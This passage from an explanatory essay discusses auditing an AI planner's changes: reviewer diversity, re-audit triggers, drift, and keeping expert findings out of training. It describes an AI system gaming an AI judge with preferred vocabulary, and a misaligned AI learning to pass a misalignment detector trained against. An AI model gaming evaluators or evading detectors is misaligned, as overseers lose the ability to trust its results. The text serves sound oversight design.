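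If no tool would help, a different kind of reviewer might. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models the choice between adding reviewers of the same kind and adding one of another kind. Suppose 20% of errors fool every engineer who learned the job from the same manuals. Adding more of these engineers can't bring the miss rate below 20%. One engineer and one outside specialist who each miss 30% of errors would together miss only 9% if their misses were independent. The model assumes this independence for reviewers who share nothing, which is optimistic.

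The company can also stop giving E the tasks where its errors get through review. If 11 of the 16 errors were in replication changes, taking those changes away from E would cut the estimated undetected errors from 74 to 23. Engineers would then have to plan the changes, and they make errors too, so the company should compare their errors with E's before it decides. It should also draw a fresh sample first, because a pattern noticed in 16 errors may be due to chance.

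### When to measure again

A result applies only to the planner, reviewers and mix of work that were audited. The company should repeat the audit when it installs a new version of E, gives the engineers new tools, replaces several engineers or starts using E for a new kind of task. In the driving experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, the safety monitor's miss rate nearly doubled when only the driver changed. Amoei and colleagues would also require a new audit after any safety signal, with named people authorized to pause the tool in the meantime.

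Between audits, the experts can examine a few dozen approved plans each month. Amoei and colleagues suggest watching for "complementarity drift", in which a model gets better on average but its errors move to the cases where clinicians also err. A rise in shared errors is one sign of it. But with two audits the size of E's, one ratio has to be nearly twice the other for the difference to be statistically significant. A change from 2.1 to 2.8 could easily be chance, so it makes sense to pool several months of samples before drawing a conclusion.

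### Keeping the findings out of training

E's developers will want the list of 16 errors, since it shows exactly what E gets wrong. If they train E on the experts' verdicts, E will probably improve, but the experts will no longer be held out.

Suppose E makes 92 undetected errors per 2,000 tasks. The experts would recognise 74 of them, and the other 18 are of kinds they can't see. Training on their verdicts removes all 74. That is a large improvement, but the next audit finds no errors, and the company concludes that almost nothing gets past its engineers. The experts' catch rate on the remaining errors is zero, though the company had measured it at 80% before the training. Examining new plans wouldn't help, because the experts would miss these kinds of error in any sample.

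The training may also teach E to satisfy the experts without improving its plans. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case where changing an AI system's instructions raised the share of its explanations that an AI judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new explanations used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

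Using an audit to accept or reject a finished planner does much less damage than training the planner against it. The forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with a list of training methods, 10% of which produce an AI that does what its developers want. A test passes 90% of the good AIs and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 attempts, nine good AIs and nine bad ones pass, so an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being good. If the developers train against the test instead, and a bad AI can easily learn to pass it, the chance is probably close to 10%.

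Selection can also do harm if it goes on long enough. If the developers audit ten versions of E and keep the one with the lowest measured clustering ratio, that ratio will typically be about 1.4 by luck alone, even if the true ratio is 2.1 for all ten. Fox and colleagues had this problem when they revised the instructions for their AI judges of clinical notes. Improvements of five to seven percentage points on 20 consultations disappeared on a separate set of 47. In their last attempt, they tested the new instructions on the separate set only once, at the very end, and therefore knew not to adopt them.

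The company can still keep E's developers informed by employing two groups of experts, one whose findings go straight to the developers and another that only carries out audits. The developers would learn whether E passed the audit, and perhaps its overall miss rate, but not which plans failed. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) provides a formal version of this arrangement, in which analysts can query a reserved data set only through an algorithm that limits how much they learn from it. Anthropic made a related choice in 2026, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, when it added a monitoring program to some of its training and modified it so that models would have no incentive to evade it.

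Findings can also leak to E through the engineers. If the audit teaches them to check the replica, and E learns from their verdicts, E will stop deleting those indexes. The company should accept this, because the audit is meant to improve review. But it should then remove index errors from the catalogue it uses to test the experts, and look for kinds of error that neither E nor the engineers have had a chance to learn about.
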